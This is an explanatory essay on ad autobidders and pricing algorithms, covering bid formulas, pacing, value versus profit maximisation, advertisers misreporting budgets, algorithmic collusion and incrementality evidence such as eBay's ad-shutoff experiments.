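# What ad autobidders and pricing algorithms show about goal-directed commercial agents

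## Automated bidding and pricing, and the economics needed to judge them

In automated bidding and automated pricing, a firm lets software make a commercial decision that an employee used to make. In online advertising, an autobidder bids in auctions for ad space. The advertiser sets a goal and some limits, such as a daily budget, and the software calculates a bid for each auction. Pricing software sets what customers pay in retail, petrol, travel and rented housing. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, define automated pricing as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices", which is broad enough to cover both a one-line rule and a neural network.

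Google alone earned about $82 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*. Advertisers used to enter their own bids for each keyword. According to *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026), this became impractical once a single campaign involved a very large number of simultaneous auctions, so the platforms offered to bid for them.

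The company that sells the ad space often runs the buyer's bidder as well. On the open web, one intermediary offers a publisher's ad slot to an exchange, and other intermediaries bid there for advertisers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Google and Meta took over both roles and replaced much of the advertisers' side with autobidding. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers, that independent autobidders also exist. An AdExchanger opinion piece, *Google's bidding change proves agentic advertising has an agency problem*, criticizes Google's position because it built the marketplace, the bidder and the measurement, and earns more when advertisers spend more.

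Pricing software has a milder version of the same problem. Sellers get the software from marketplaces such as Amazon or from vendors such as BQool. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that a marketplace gains from higher prices if it takes a commission on sales, and that a vendor keeps its subscribers by keeping them profitable.

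### Four kinds of system

The simplest kind of pricing algorithm is the fixed-rule repricer, which sets a seller's price by a rule based on rivals' prices. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 pricing products from 130 firms, using the vendors' descriptions because the code is proprietary. One of these products, Prisync, lets a seller set a rule such as staying 5 euros above the cheapest competitor, as long as the price is at least 5 euros above cost. The seller specifies nearly everything, including which rivals to watch, how to react to them, and the minimum and maximum prices. The software only monitors rivals and applies the rule, quickly and across thousands of products.

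Even so, the owner has many choices. For an experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues built a simplified copy of a commercial dashboard. Participants chose a starting price, a rule for rounds in which they held the "Buy Box" (the slot where a marketplace displays the cheapest offer), a rule for rounds in which they did not, and what to do at the upper and lower price limits. These menu options can be combined into 67,068 distinct strategies.

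Automated pricing can also lead to expensive mistakes. INSEAD Knowledge's *How pricing automation is impacting e-commerce* describes a repricer that, in December 2014, kept slightly undercutting competitors without constant human supervision. Goods sold on Amazon for as little as one cent, and some sellers lost their whole stock within an hour. The article also describes the reverse, in which one program set its price above a rival's, the rival's program set its price slightly below the first's, and neither had a ceiling. If the first program prices 10% above the second and the second prices 1% below the first, each full round raises both prices by about 9%.

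A second kind of software estimates demand and then optimises the price. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), it combines data on prices, volumes, stock and customers' responsiveness, forecasts how sales would change at different prices, compares the results against a goal such as revenue or profit, and applies the best price. The owner chooses the goal and supplies data, but doesn't instruct the system to match or undercut anyone.

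In most autobidders, a model predicts what each ad slot is worth to the advertiser, and the autobidder multiplies that prediction by a number it adjusts during the campaign. If the multiplier is 0.8, the autobidder bids $1.60 for a click with a predicted value of $2. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) models autobidding with this rule. Google says its Smart Bidding product sets a separate bid in every auction.

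The third kind learns by experimenting. The owner still chooses a goal (BQool offers a range from fast turnover to high profit per unit), but the software works out how to reach it by trying prices and keeping those that work best. It may charge a price just to see how customers and rivals react. Calzolari and Hanspach distinguish these products by whether they weigh future profits, how much they experiment, and how much they know about the market at the start, such as that demand tends to rise when prices fall. Experiments on live customers cost money, so vendors often do part of the training in simulated markets. The two methods that dominate the research are Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, and bandit learning, which uses only the learner's own payoffs to find the action with the highest payoff.

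The border between the second and third kinds is not sharp. In its highlights of 2025, Google (2025) promoted Smart Bidding Exploration, in which the advertiser accepts a looser target for return on spending and the bidder tries traffic it would otherwise skip. Google, which sells the product, reports 19% more conversions (sales, sign-ups or whatever action the advertiser counts) on average, but this figure does not measure profit.

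The last of the four types is the language-model agent. Its owner writes an instruction in ordinary prose, and the model turns it into a price, a bid or a pricing rule. This is the loosest specification of the four, because the instruction may never say what to maximise or how to trade one aim against another. So far, commercial versions tend to give advice. Google's advertising product, for example, now includes Ask Advisor, a prompt-driven assistant that explains results and leaves the advertiser to change the strategy. Hillenbrand and colleagues let some human participants consult a chatbot while building a repricer, and ran separate simulations in which language models built the repricers themselves.

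Owners choose how much control to keep separately from what kind of software to use. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment that compared full delegation with an arrangement that let people override the algorithm, which they did repeatedly. Actual firms may trust their algorithms more. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that, according to developers of petrol-pricing software, a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention.

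### How many firms use them

A commonly quoted figure is that autobidders handle more than 80% of online ad traffic. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to "recent estimates" and cites work by Deng and co-authors. An earlier version of that work, *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022), takes the figure from a source dated 2020, so it is at least six years old. Google's undated page *Deliver better results with automated bidding* says that more than 80% of Google advertisers use automated bidding, but this is a share of advertisers, not of traffic or money. Neither figure is a good measure of 2026, but nothing suggests that use of autobidding has fallen, and *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, from October 2026, calls it the prevalent way to manage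 campaigns.

Pricing software is harder to count because sellers do not announce it, so researchers mostly infer its use from how prices move. For *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) collected prices for about 2 million Amazon products. They classed a seller as a user of algorithms if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the market average. By this test, the average share of algorithm users across search keywords was 31%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The test would wrongly include sellers who react by hand to the same change in wholesale cost and miss software that holds a price steady.

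*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that a much-cited earlier study found algorithms setting the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon in 2015. These two results come from different methods and products, so they don't show that the use of pricing algorithms stood still for a decade. Calzolari and Hanspach expect that it has risen considerably since 2015, and point out that a basic repricer costs a few dozen euros a month.

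Outside online retail, the use of pricing software varies by trade. Clark and Ershov describe a study that looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour at German petrol stations, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. About 20% of stations showed at least two such shifts within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017, when the software came on the market. Spann and colleagues cite a study of American apartment buildings, based on data on when property managers adopted rent-setting software. By 2019, at least 25% of the buildings, with 34% of the units, had it.

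Pricing algorithms that follow fixed rules still seem to be by far the most common kind. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found rule-based pricing everywhere in the Swedish petrol market and AI at only a handful of stations. Three of the four big chains bought their rule-based software from outside providers. According to the OECD, Italy's competition authority found a similar pattern on domestic air routes in 2024, with most pricing tools still relying on rules and human control. In September 2026, Hillenbrand and colleagues described rule-based tools as "vastly more prevalent" in e-commerce than learning ones, but their source was a 2023 paper. That paper, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), described "a few retailers" starting to use AI. A December 2025 revision instead described an industry shifting toward AI, so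 the balance may have moved more than the published counts show.

### Two auction formats

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. Suppose a click is worth $5 to an advertiser and the best rival bid is $3. The advertiser pays $3 whether it bids $4, $5 or $50. Bidding below $5 risks losing clicks that would sell for less than they are worth to the advertiser, and the only extra clicks it could win by bidding above $5 would cost more than they are worth, so its best bid is $5. This argument assumes that the bidder maximizes value minus payment. Many autobidders have a different objective, so the argument does not apply to them without changes.

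In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. Bidding $5 for a click worth $5 leaves no gain, so the bidder has to guess what rivals will bid and offer just enough to beat them. Google moved its exchange for display ads to this format in September 2019, and Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020.

The second-price idea also applies when a results page has several ad slots. Zhao and Berman explain that Amazon uses a "generalised" version, in which each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked one place below, adjusted for the ad's relevance.

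### Competitive, monopoly and supracompetitive prices

Judging whether software has pushed prices up requires a benchmark, and a small example supplies one. Two sellers offer similar products and have no costs. Each sells

quantity = 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price).

A seller that raises its price by 1 loses two sales, and its rival picks up one of them. The sellers have no costs, so profit is price times quantity. If the rival charges *r*, a seller's most profitable price is (10 + *r*)/4. Both sellers are charging their most profitable price only when each charges 10/3, or about 3.33. Each then sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2, and neither can gain by changing only its own price in a single round. Economists call this the Nash price, after the mathematician John Nash. This section uses it as the competitive price, though it is well above cost.

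If one owner controls both products and charges a common price *p*, each product sells 10 − *p* units and earns a profit of *p*(10 − *p*). This profit is highest at the monopoly price, *p* = 5, where each product earns 25.

Any price above 3.33 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause, and the term does not imply wrongdoing. Researchers often report a profit gain, which places profit on a scale from 0 at the Nash level to 1 at the monopoly level. If both sellers charge 4, each earns 24 and the profit gain is 0.64. The results are the same if both charge 6, so the measure does not distinguish a price somewhat below the monopoly level from one above it. Calculating the profit gain also requires knowing costs and the demand formula. Researchers set both in simulations but usually do not know them in field studies, where they have to use margins or comparisons between markets instead.

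In a single round, the two sellers won't both charge 5, because each could earn more by undercutting the other. If one charges 5, the other's most profitable price is 3.75, at which it sells 7.5 units and earns 28.1. The seller charging 5 then earns only 18.75. The incentive to undercut disappears only when both charge 3.33.

Cutting the price can lose money when the sellers compete repeatedly. Suppose both charge 5 until one cuts, and then both charge 3.33 for good. The cut gains the seller 3.1 once and costs it 2.8 in every later round, so it has lost money overall by the second round after the cut. A seller does better to stay at 5 if it values a unit of profit next round at 0.53 or more of a unit today. If the rival took ten rounds to notice the cut, that threshold would rise to 0.94. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes shortens the delay, which is the main reason competition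 authorities worry about it.

But repetition only makes high prices possible and doesn't guarantee them. In the game that Hillenbrand and colleagues designed, two sellers of the same product commit to a repricer for 50 rounds and may charge any whole number from 2 to 10. Any of these nine prices can persist as an equilibrium. We can't tell from theory alone which one real software will reach, which is why so much of the evidence comes from simulation and experiment.

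### Two things to ask of such a system

Assessing these systems requires asking whether the objective, meaning the quantity the software maximises together with its limits, matches what the owner wants. This is hard to judge for advertising, though it can look easy for pricing because profit is measurable. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that the true economic value of advertising is hard to quantify "beyond crude proxy measures". A proxy is a measurable stand-in, such as a count of clicks or recorded sales, and software that maximises it may not deliver the value it stands for, even when there is only one advertiser and no rivals.

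When many such agents interact, each can do its job perfectly and the result can still be bad for somebody. At a price of 3.33, each seller in the example is charging the best price given the other's, yet both earn less than they could. Both are satisfied at 5, but their customers pay 50% more. The harm may not always fall on customers. When Zhao and Berman simulated sellers that learned ad bids and prices together, and shoppers' search costs were high, the sellers settled on low bids and on prices below the competitive level.

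## What an autobidder is told to maximise

Advertising platforms offer a short menu of autobidding goals, each with a quantity to maximise and limits to respect. The oldest, according to Aggarwal and colleagues, is budget optimisation, in which the advertiser supplies keywords and a daily budget and the autobidder buys as many clicks as it can. Target cost per acquisition (target CPA) maximises conversions instead of clicks and adds a limit on their average cost. Target return on ad spend (target ROAS) weights each conversion by its value, so a $200 sale counts four times as much as a $50 sale. A 500% target, the example in Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, means $5 of conversion value for each dollar spent on advertising.

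For target CPA, let *q* be the predicted probability that winning an auction leads to a conversion, *B* the budget and *T* the target. The autobidder chooses which auctions to win so as to

maximise the sum of *q* over the auctions it wins,

subject to total spending ≤ *B*

and total spending ≤ *T* × (sum of *q* over the auctions it wins).

Budget optimisation drops the last line and uses the probability of a click as *q*. Target ROAS multiplies each *q* by the value of the conversion and replaces *T* with the spending allowed per dollar of value, which is 0.2 for a 500% target. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) still starts from this problem and allows several cost limits at once.

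Money appears only in the limits. Saving a dollar is worth nothing to the autobidder unless the dollar can buy another conversion.

Products differ in how they treat the target. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* describes an attempt to keep the average cost per conversion equal to the target, with some conversions costing more and some less. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) distinguishes this from a cost cap, which only sets an upper limit. If the advertiser sets a cap too high, it has no effect and the autobidder just spreads the budget over the day, whereas a target set too high may lead the autobidder to pay more than the market requires and run out of money early. One reason to be careful with a target is that if conversions cost exactly the target *T* on average, getting the most conversions is the same as spending the most money.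 Most of the theory assumes a cap, and so does the derivation below.

### Deriving the bid

In a second-price auction the price *p* is the highest rival bid, so the autobidder's own bid determines only whether it wins. If the autobidder knew all of the day's auctions in advance, its task would be to pick the best set to buy within the limits.

The standard method replaces each limit with a charge, measured in conversions. Let *M* be the charge for using a dollar of the budget, and *L* the charge for using a dollar of room under the target. Winning an auction adds *q* expected conversions and uses *p* dollars of budget, for a charge of *Mp*. It also uses *p* dollars of room under the target, but it creates *Tq* dollars of new room, because each conversion entitles the autobidder to spend another *T*. The auction is worth winning if

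*q* − *Mp* − *L*(*p* − *Tq*) > 0,

which rearranges to *p* < *q*(1 + *LT*)/(*L* + *M*). The autobidder wins exactly the auctions that pass this test if it always bids

bid = *q*(1 + *LT*)/(*L* + *M*).

In the numerator, the 1 is the value of the conversion itself and *LT* is the value of the extra spending it allows. The denominator is the sum of the two penalties on each dollar spent. A limit that does not bind has a multiplier of zero.

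For example, a campaign might be able to buy 100 sales for $5 each in advertising and any number more for $15 each. The target is $10 per sale, and *M* is 0 because the budget is ample. The first 100 sales cost $500, but the target allows $1,000 for them, which leaves $500 of room. Each further sale costs $15 and adds $10 of room, so it uses up $5. An extra dollar of room would therefore buy a fifth of a sale, so *L* is 0.2. The formula gives a bid of (1 + 0.2 × 10)/0.2 = $15 per expected sale, which is $5 above the target. For a click with a 2% chance of producing a sale, the bid is 30 cents.

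If the budget is cut to $1,250, the campaign can afford the 100 cheap sales and 50 expensive ones, at an average of $8.33, so the target no longer binds and *L* is 0. An extra dollar of budget would buy a fifteenth of a sale, so *M* is 1/15 and the bid per expected sale, 1/*M*, is again $15. When both limits bind, the bid per expected sale is a weighted average of *T* and 1/*M*.

Aggarwal and colleagues show that, with the right multipliers, this bid reproduces the best possible selection of auctions. The result requires an auction where a profit-maximising bidder would bid its true value, such as a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, the best bid is not a fixed multiple of *q*.

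### Pacing

The day's auctions aren't known in advance, so an autobidder has to estimate *L* and *M* and correct the estimates as it goes, which engineers call pacing. Chen suggests finding a starting bid by replaying a similar past day's auctions at different bids until the simulated spending matches the budget.

During the day, the autobidder repeatedly checks spending against two benchmarks. The first is a schedule, usually based on expected traffic. If 2% of the day's auctions are expected in a certain quarter of an hour, the schedule allows $2 of a $100 budget for that period. If the campaign spends only $1.50, the autobidder lowers *M*, which raises all its bids. If the campaign spends $2.50, it raises *M*. The second benchmark is *T* times the number of conversions. If five conversions with a $10 target have cost $60, the autobidder raises *L*, which pulls the bid per conversion down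 towards the target. If they have cost $40, it lowers *L* and can bid higher. The size of each correction depends on the size of the gap.

A schedule based on traffic works well if auctions are similar all day. If the last dollar spent in the evening buys more than the last dollar spent in the morning, the campaign should move money to the evening. More generally, *DARA* (2026) states that with diminishing returns, the best split of a budget equalises the return on the last dollar across all periods. Pacing can keep a campaign close to its schedule, but it doesn't correct a schedule that splits the budget poorly.

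Autobidders also have to work with late information. When advertisers pay per click, the charge arrives some time after the ad appears. An autobidder that ignores the delay will keep raising its bid because spending looks low, then overspend when the clicks come in. Sales are rarer and often take even longer. Chen therefore suggests counting predicted conversions instead of recorded ones, and regularly recalibrating the predictions against actual results. This makes the controls steadier, but the autobidder is then partly checking its costs against its own forecasts. If it predicts too many conversions, the campaign can exceed its cost target while appearing to meet it.

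Pacing algorithms have fairly good mathematical guarantees under favourable conditions. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one for a bidder with both a budget and a return-on-spend constraint, in auctions drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The algorithm's regret, the value it loses compared with the best bidding in hindsight, grows at most with the square root of the number of auctions, so with a hundred times as many auctions, the bound on the average loss per auction is ten times smaller. The basic version may miss the return-on-spend target slightly, but a refined version meets both constraints strictly. No comparable guarantee is possible if values and prices can change arbitrarily.

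### Average cost and marginal cost

Even with perfect pacing, the objective may not be a good one. In the campaign with the ample budget, suppose each sale is worth $10 to the firm before advertising costs, and that the ads really cause the sales. The autobidder buys the first 100 sales at $5 each and another 100 at $15 each, then has to stop because the average cost has reached $10.

| | Stop at 100 sales | Buy 200 sales |
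|---|---|---|
| Advertising cost | $500 | $2,000 |
| Average cost per sale | $5 | $10 |
| Cost of the last sale | $5 | $15 |
| Value of the sales | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit | $500 | $0 |

The autobidder has done exactly what the advertiser asked, but it has paid $1,500 for sales worth $1,000. That $500 loss cancels the $500 earned on the cheap sales. The average cost doesn't show the loss because it combines the cheap sales with the expensive ones.

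Economists call such an autobidder a value maximiser, since it maximises the total value it wins within its spending limits. A profit maximiser instead maximises that value minus what it pays. With an ample budget, it would bid $10 per expected sale, buy the 100 cheap sales and refuse the rest. The value maximiser limits the average cost of its sales, while the profit maximiser limits the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more sale.

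Value maximisation is practical because advertisers don't have to state what a conversion is worth in money, as they would for an autobidder that maximises profit. Aggarwal and colleagues note that advertisers can find this hard to state. A newsletter sign-up, for instance, has no obvious price.

A firm that does know its values can still maximise profit with a target, by setting it at $5 instead of $10. Even a target of $7 would be too high, because the autobidder would buy 25 of the $15 sales and profit would fall to $375. To find the right target, the firm needs to know how costs rise with volume. Google's *Target CPA bidding* describes a simulator that estimates how a change in the target would affect the number of conversions. If the simulator showed 100 sales at a target of $5 and 200 at $10, the firm would have to work out for itself that the second hundred would cost $15 each. A firm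 that simply enters what a sale is worth as its target will break even at best.

### Are such targets irrational?

On the standard economic view, a profit-maximising firm should not need a target. In a second-price auction it should bid what a conversion is worth, and a target CPA takes away its direct control over marginal cost. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) sets out this objection and mentions two common replies, that some firms may care about volume for its own sake and that targets are easier to set and check than detailed bids.

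Mehta and Perlroth, both at Google, offer a different reply. They keep the assumption that firms maximise profit but drop the assumption that the auctioneer will follow its own rules. In their model, the auctioneer announces a second-price auction with a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. The bidder then submits either a maximum bid per conversion or a target average. The auctioneer can change the reserve price after seeing the bidder's submission and before the auctions run.

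In a simple version with one bidder, a conversion is worth $10 to the bidder, and the owners of the ad slots set minimum prices spread evenly, so that 50 conversions are available below $5 and 100 below $10. If the auctioneer keeps its word, the bidder bids $10, gets 100 conversions at an average of $5 and makes $500. If the auctioneer can't be trusted, it will respond to a $10 bid by raising the reserve price to $10 and taking the whole profit, so the bidder does best to bid $5. It then gets 50 conversions, all at $5, and makes $250. The auctioneer also receives $250.

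If the bidder instead submits a target of $5, the auctioneer receives $5 per conversion whatever it does, so it earns the most by selling as many as possible. Raising the reserve price would make the cheap slots more expensive, and the bidder could then buy fewer of the expensive ones without exceeding its target, so sales and revenue would fall. The auctioneer therefore leaves the reserve price at zero, the bidder gets all 100 conversions, and each side ends up with $500.

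Mehta and Perlroth prove that the bidder also prefers a target when it has competitors, if the auctioneer can set a separate reserve price for each bidder and query. This preference depends only on what the bidder believes, so even an honest auctioneer may gain by offering targets to advertisers who distrust it. The paper also gives an example in which the auctioneer does not gain. If the auctioneer can bind itself to its rules, the two formats give the same result, so there is no reason to prefer or avoid targets.

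I would not read this as a defence of how the firm in the table behaved.

The bidder in the model sets a target of $5, at which its last conversion costs exactly the $10 it is worth. With a target of $10 it would make no profit, like the firm in the table. The argument supports using a target only for a firm that knows the price landscape well enough to choose a good one. The model also covers only a single encounter, and Mehta and Perlroth acknowledge that repeated dealing, experiments and outside audits give advertisers other ways to check on an auctioneer. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't establish how much of the actual use of targets comes from distrust.

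### Misstating targets and budgets

A firm that picks its target for the result it produces may enter a number that isn't its true limit. Even a value maximiser may have reason to misstate its limits, because other autobidders react to its own. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) study a game in which advertisers first report a budget or a target, and their autobidders then bid until none can do better.

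The example has two advertisers and four ad slots in second-price auctions. Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and Advertiser 2 has $49. Each autobidder multiplies its advertiser's values by a single number. In each cell, Advertiser 1's figure comes first.

| Slot | Values | Bids if Advertiser 1 reports $20 | Bids if it reports $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 and 1 | 1.47 and 0.91 | 2.10 and 0.22 |
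| B | 40 and 20 | 28.00 and 18.20 | 40.00 and 4.35 |
| C | 30 and 25 | 21.00 and 22.75 | 30.00 and 5.43 |
| D | 20 and 100 | 14.00 and 91.00 | 20.00 and 21.74 |

If Advertiser 1 reports its budget honestly, it wins slots A and B for $19.11. If it reports half its budget, it wins A, B and C for $10. In the second case, Advertiser 1's autobidder bids more per unit of value, which raises the price of slot C to $30 for Advertiser 2. Advertiser 2 is already paying $20 for slot D and can't afford both. Advertiser 2's autobidder therefore loses nothing by bidding low on the first three slots, and those low bids are the prices Advertiser 1 pays.

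Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers can sometimes gain by misreporting in both first-price and second-price auctions, whether the limit is a budget or a target. Honest reporting is best in a first-price auction if every autobidder must use a single multiplier, but advertisers might split their campaigns to get around this rule because a single multiplier is not the best way to bid in that format. For two advertisers, honest reporting is also best in both formats when their values are closely aligned across ad slots, which suggests that misreporting matters less where competition is strong everywhere.

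Their test of honesty is very strict, however, because an auction passes only if the worst outcome after an honest report is at least as good as the best outcome after any false one. In the example, Advertiser 1 could also win slots A, B and C with an honest budget of $20, if the multipliers settled at 1 and 0.43. The apparent gain from lying depends on which equilibrium the autobidders reach, and the advertiser doesn't control that.

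Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, compare the worst outcome of honest reporting with the worst outcome of misreporting, and the best with the best. By either comparison, an advertiser in a second-price auction gains nothing by understating its target CPA. They prove this for any number of advertisers if autobidders can bid freely on each query, and for two advertisers if each must use a single multiplier. This greatly weakens the case for misreporting targets, but the result doesn't extend to budgets. It also assumes that advertisers want as much value as possible within a true target. The firm in the earlier table doesn't, so it would still do better to enter $5 than $10.

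Some advertisers have preferences that no target or budget can express, such as a growing reluctance to spend. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) models such advertisers choosing their budgets strategically in first-price auctions. If two advertisers set only budgets and compete for one type of ad slot, they split the slots in proportion to their budgets. Against a rival with a budget of $1, an advertiser therefore needs $9 to get 90% of the slots and $99 to get 99%.

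Even so, the waste is limited. When every advertiser has settled on a budget it has no reason to change, the total that advertisers are willing to pay for the ads they win is at least half of what it would be under the best possible allocation. The guarantee falls to a quarter if advertisers randomise or don't know each other's preferences. If advertisers can't set budgets, only a maximum bid or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers, because they have no protection against an unexpectedly large bill.

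## What the bidding target leaves out

The firm that set a $10 target lost money on its expensive sales even though its ads caused every sale the platform counted. Real platforms don't know which sales their ads caused. They usually record a conversion when someone buys within a set time of clicking an ad, or sometimes just seeing it. An ordinary autobidder doesn't distinguish incremental sales, which would not have happened without the ad, from the rest.

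The autobidder bids in proportion to the predicted probability of a conversion. That probability is highest for people who already intend to buy, so the bidding is biased toward them.

Suppose a shop earns $20 per sale before advertising costs. It can spend $200 to show an ad to either 1,000 regular customers or 1,000 newcomers.

| | Regular customers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers without the ad | 100 | 10 |
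| Buyers with the ad, all recorded as conversions | 105 | 30 |
| Cost per recorded sale | $1.90 | $6.67 |
| Incremental sales | 5 | 20 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $40 | $10 |
| Profit from advertising | −$100 | $200 |

With a budget of $200, the autobidder spends everything on the regular customers and reports 105 sales at an ad cost of $1.90 each. The shop would have been $100 better off without advertising. A target of $10 per sale doesn't prevent this, since the cost per sale is well below $10 for both groups. The autobidder bids 3.5 times as much for a regular customer as for a newcomer, when it should bid four times as much for the newcomer. This can happen even if it predicts perfectly who will buy, so better predictions of that wouldn't help.

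In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measure the problem as the share of recorded conversions that are not incremental. In the example, this share is 95% for the regular customers and 33% for the newcomers. The researchers work at TikTok, which buys advertising to attract new users, and they found that the platform consistently recorded more new users than experiments showed the ads had brought in. The share can also be negative if ads bring in more people than the platform records, for example when people see an ad and later come by a route that the platform doesn't connect with it.

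### eBay switches off its ads

The best-known evidence comes from eBay, which used its own algorithms to manage more than 100 million search keywords. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes what happened when the company stopped some of its ads.

In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes", on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. It kept paying on Google, which served as a comparison. About 99.5% of the clicks still arrived, because people who were looking for eBay used the free link instead. In a later test, eBay switched off the same kind of ad in half of Germany's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales, although a test with so few regions could easily miss a small one.

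Ads for other searches, such as "used gibson les paul", might reach people who don't have eBay in mind. For 60 days, eBay stopped these ads on Google in 68 of the 210 US media markets. In those markets, sales within 24 hours of an ad click, which eBay normally credited to advertising, fell by more than 72%. But the ads appeared to add only 0.66% to total sales, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

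Blake and his co-authors then compared the return on investment from the experiment with the return that conventional methods would have reported.

| Method | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Relating sales to ad spending | 4,173% |
| The same, adjusting for region and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%) |

A return of −63% means that a dollar of advertising brought in 37 cents of revenue. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on public estimates of $51 million in annual spending and $2.9 billion in revenue, as eBay's own accounts were confidential. If eBay actually spent less than about $19 million, the ads paid for themselves. But the conventional estimates of the return use the same spending figure, so an error in that figure would not explain why they are so much higher.

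The ads increased purchases by new users and by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. They had almost no effect on people who bought more than three times a year, but most of the money went on those people's clicks. Counting incremental clicks would not have solved the problem either. More than half of the lost paid clicks were not replaced by clicks on free search results, yet eBay lost no measurable revenue.

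The eBay result may not apply to every firm, because eBay was already famous and ranked high in the free results. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a similar test at the car-shopping site Edmunds.com, which ranked lower. Edmunds lost half of its paid traffic when it switched off ads on its own name. The eBay study also covers only short-term sales. Rivals might bid on a company's name if the company stops doing so, although Blake and colleagues saw no sign of this at eBay.

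I think the main problem was the objective, because the algorithms were optimizing for sales that ads often had not caused. eBay's own choice also mattered, because it could find this out only by deliberately giving up some advertising. It didn't help that Google advised advertisers at the time to calculate their return from sales made through its ads, which assumes that the ads caused those sales.

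### Can more data replace an experiment?

An advertiser that doesn't want to switch off its ads might compare people who saw them with similar people who didn't. This comparison can mislead because the platform chose who saw the ads, partly by predicting who would buy.

Facebook's own experiments, called lift tests, avoid this problem. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that the system randomly assigns users to a test group or a control group. The ad competes for users in both groups, but if it wins a place in front of someone in the control group, the system shows the next-best ad instead. The difference in sales between the groups therefore measures the campaign's effect on the kind of people the algorithm would choose.

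In *Close Enough*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) used 663 of these experiments to check what the statistical methods would have found without the control group. They had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than most advertisers can get. The table shows the results at three stages, from early steps such as viewing a page to late ones such as buying. Lift is the percentage by which the ads raised the outcome.

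| Stage | Median true lift | Median error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 28% | 115 |
| Middle | 19% | 107 |
| Late | 6% | 62 |

At every stage, the typical error is several times the typical effect. Gordon and colleagues suspect that such methods will not work until platforms record more about how each auction selected its ads. Here the data are at fault, so an advertiser could choose the right objective and still have no reliable way to calculate it, much like a seller whose pricing software misjudges demand.

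Experiments take time and involve withholding ads from people who might have responded. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) notes that advertisers won't run one for every campaign. It proposes making small random holdouts a routine part of all advertising and using the results to train a model that predicts how ads affect individuals.

TikTok's system also uses a limited number of experiments to train a model that estimates incremental sign-ups on days without an experiment, based on things like the season and the level of ad spending. After TikTok changed its budgets and traffic strategy with the help of these estimates, the non-incremental share fell by about 15 percentage points. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

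If the shop discovers that half of all recorded sales are incremental and halves its target, all bids fall in proportion, so the autobidder in the example would still offer 3.5 times as much for a regular customer. To correct this, the shop would have to put the two groups in separate campaigns with different targets, or change what the autobidder predicts.

### Bidding for incremental sales

An autobidder can instead predict how much an ad will raise the probability of a sale and bid in proportion to that increase. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) tested this on Yahoo's ad-buying platform with five advertisers. One bidder always bid zero, to show how many people would act without the ads. For the first advertiser, a conventional autobidder produced 11.2% more actions than this baseline, and one that bid on the predicted increase produced 28.7% more. The second autobidder also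 won more ad slots at a lower average price, because it avoided the users that everyone else was competing for.

Despite results like this, intermediaries that buy ads for clients had little reason to adopt the method. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) points out that the usual billing rules give them no incentive to pursue incremental effects. In the shop's case, a better autobidder would report 30 sales and a worse one 105, so the client might well switch to the worse one.

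More recent evidence suggests the approach can work at scale, though the size of the gain is uncertain. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) reports an eight-week online test of a system that chose whom to target by estimated incremental value. The system raised a measure of long-term value by 7.2% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 14.1%). The test covered the whole system, including some deliberate experimentation and a rule against targeting people when the expected effect was negative, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

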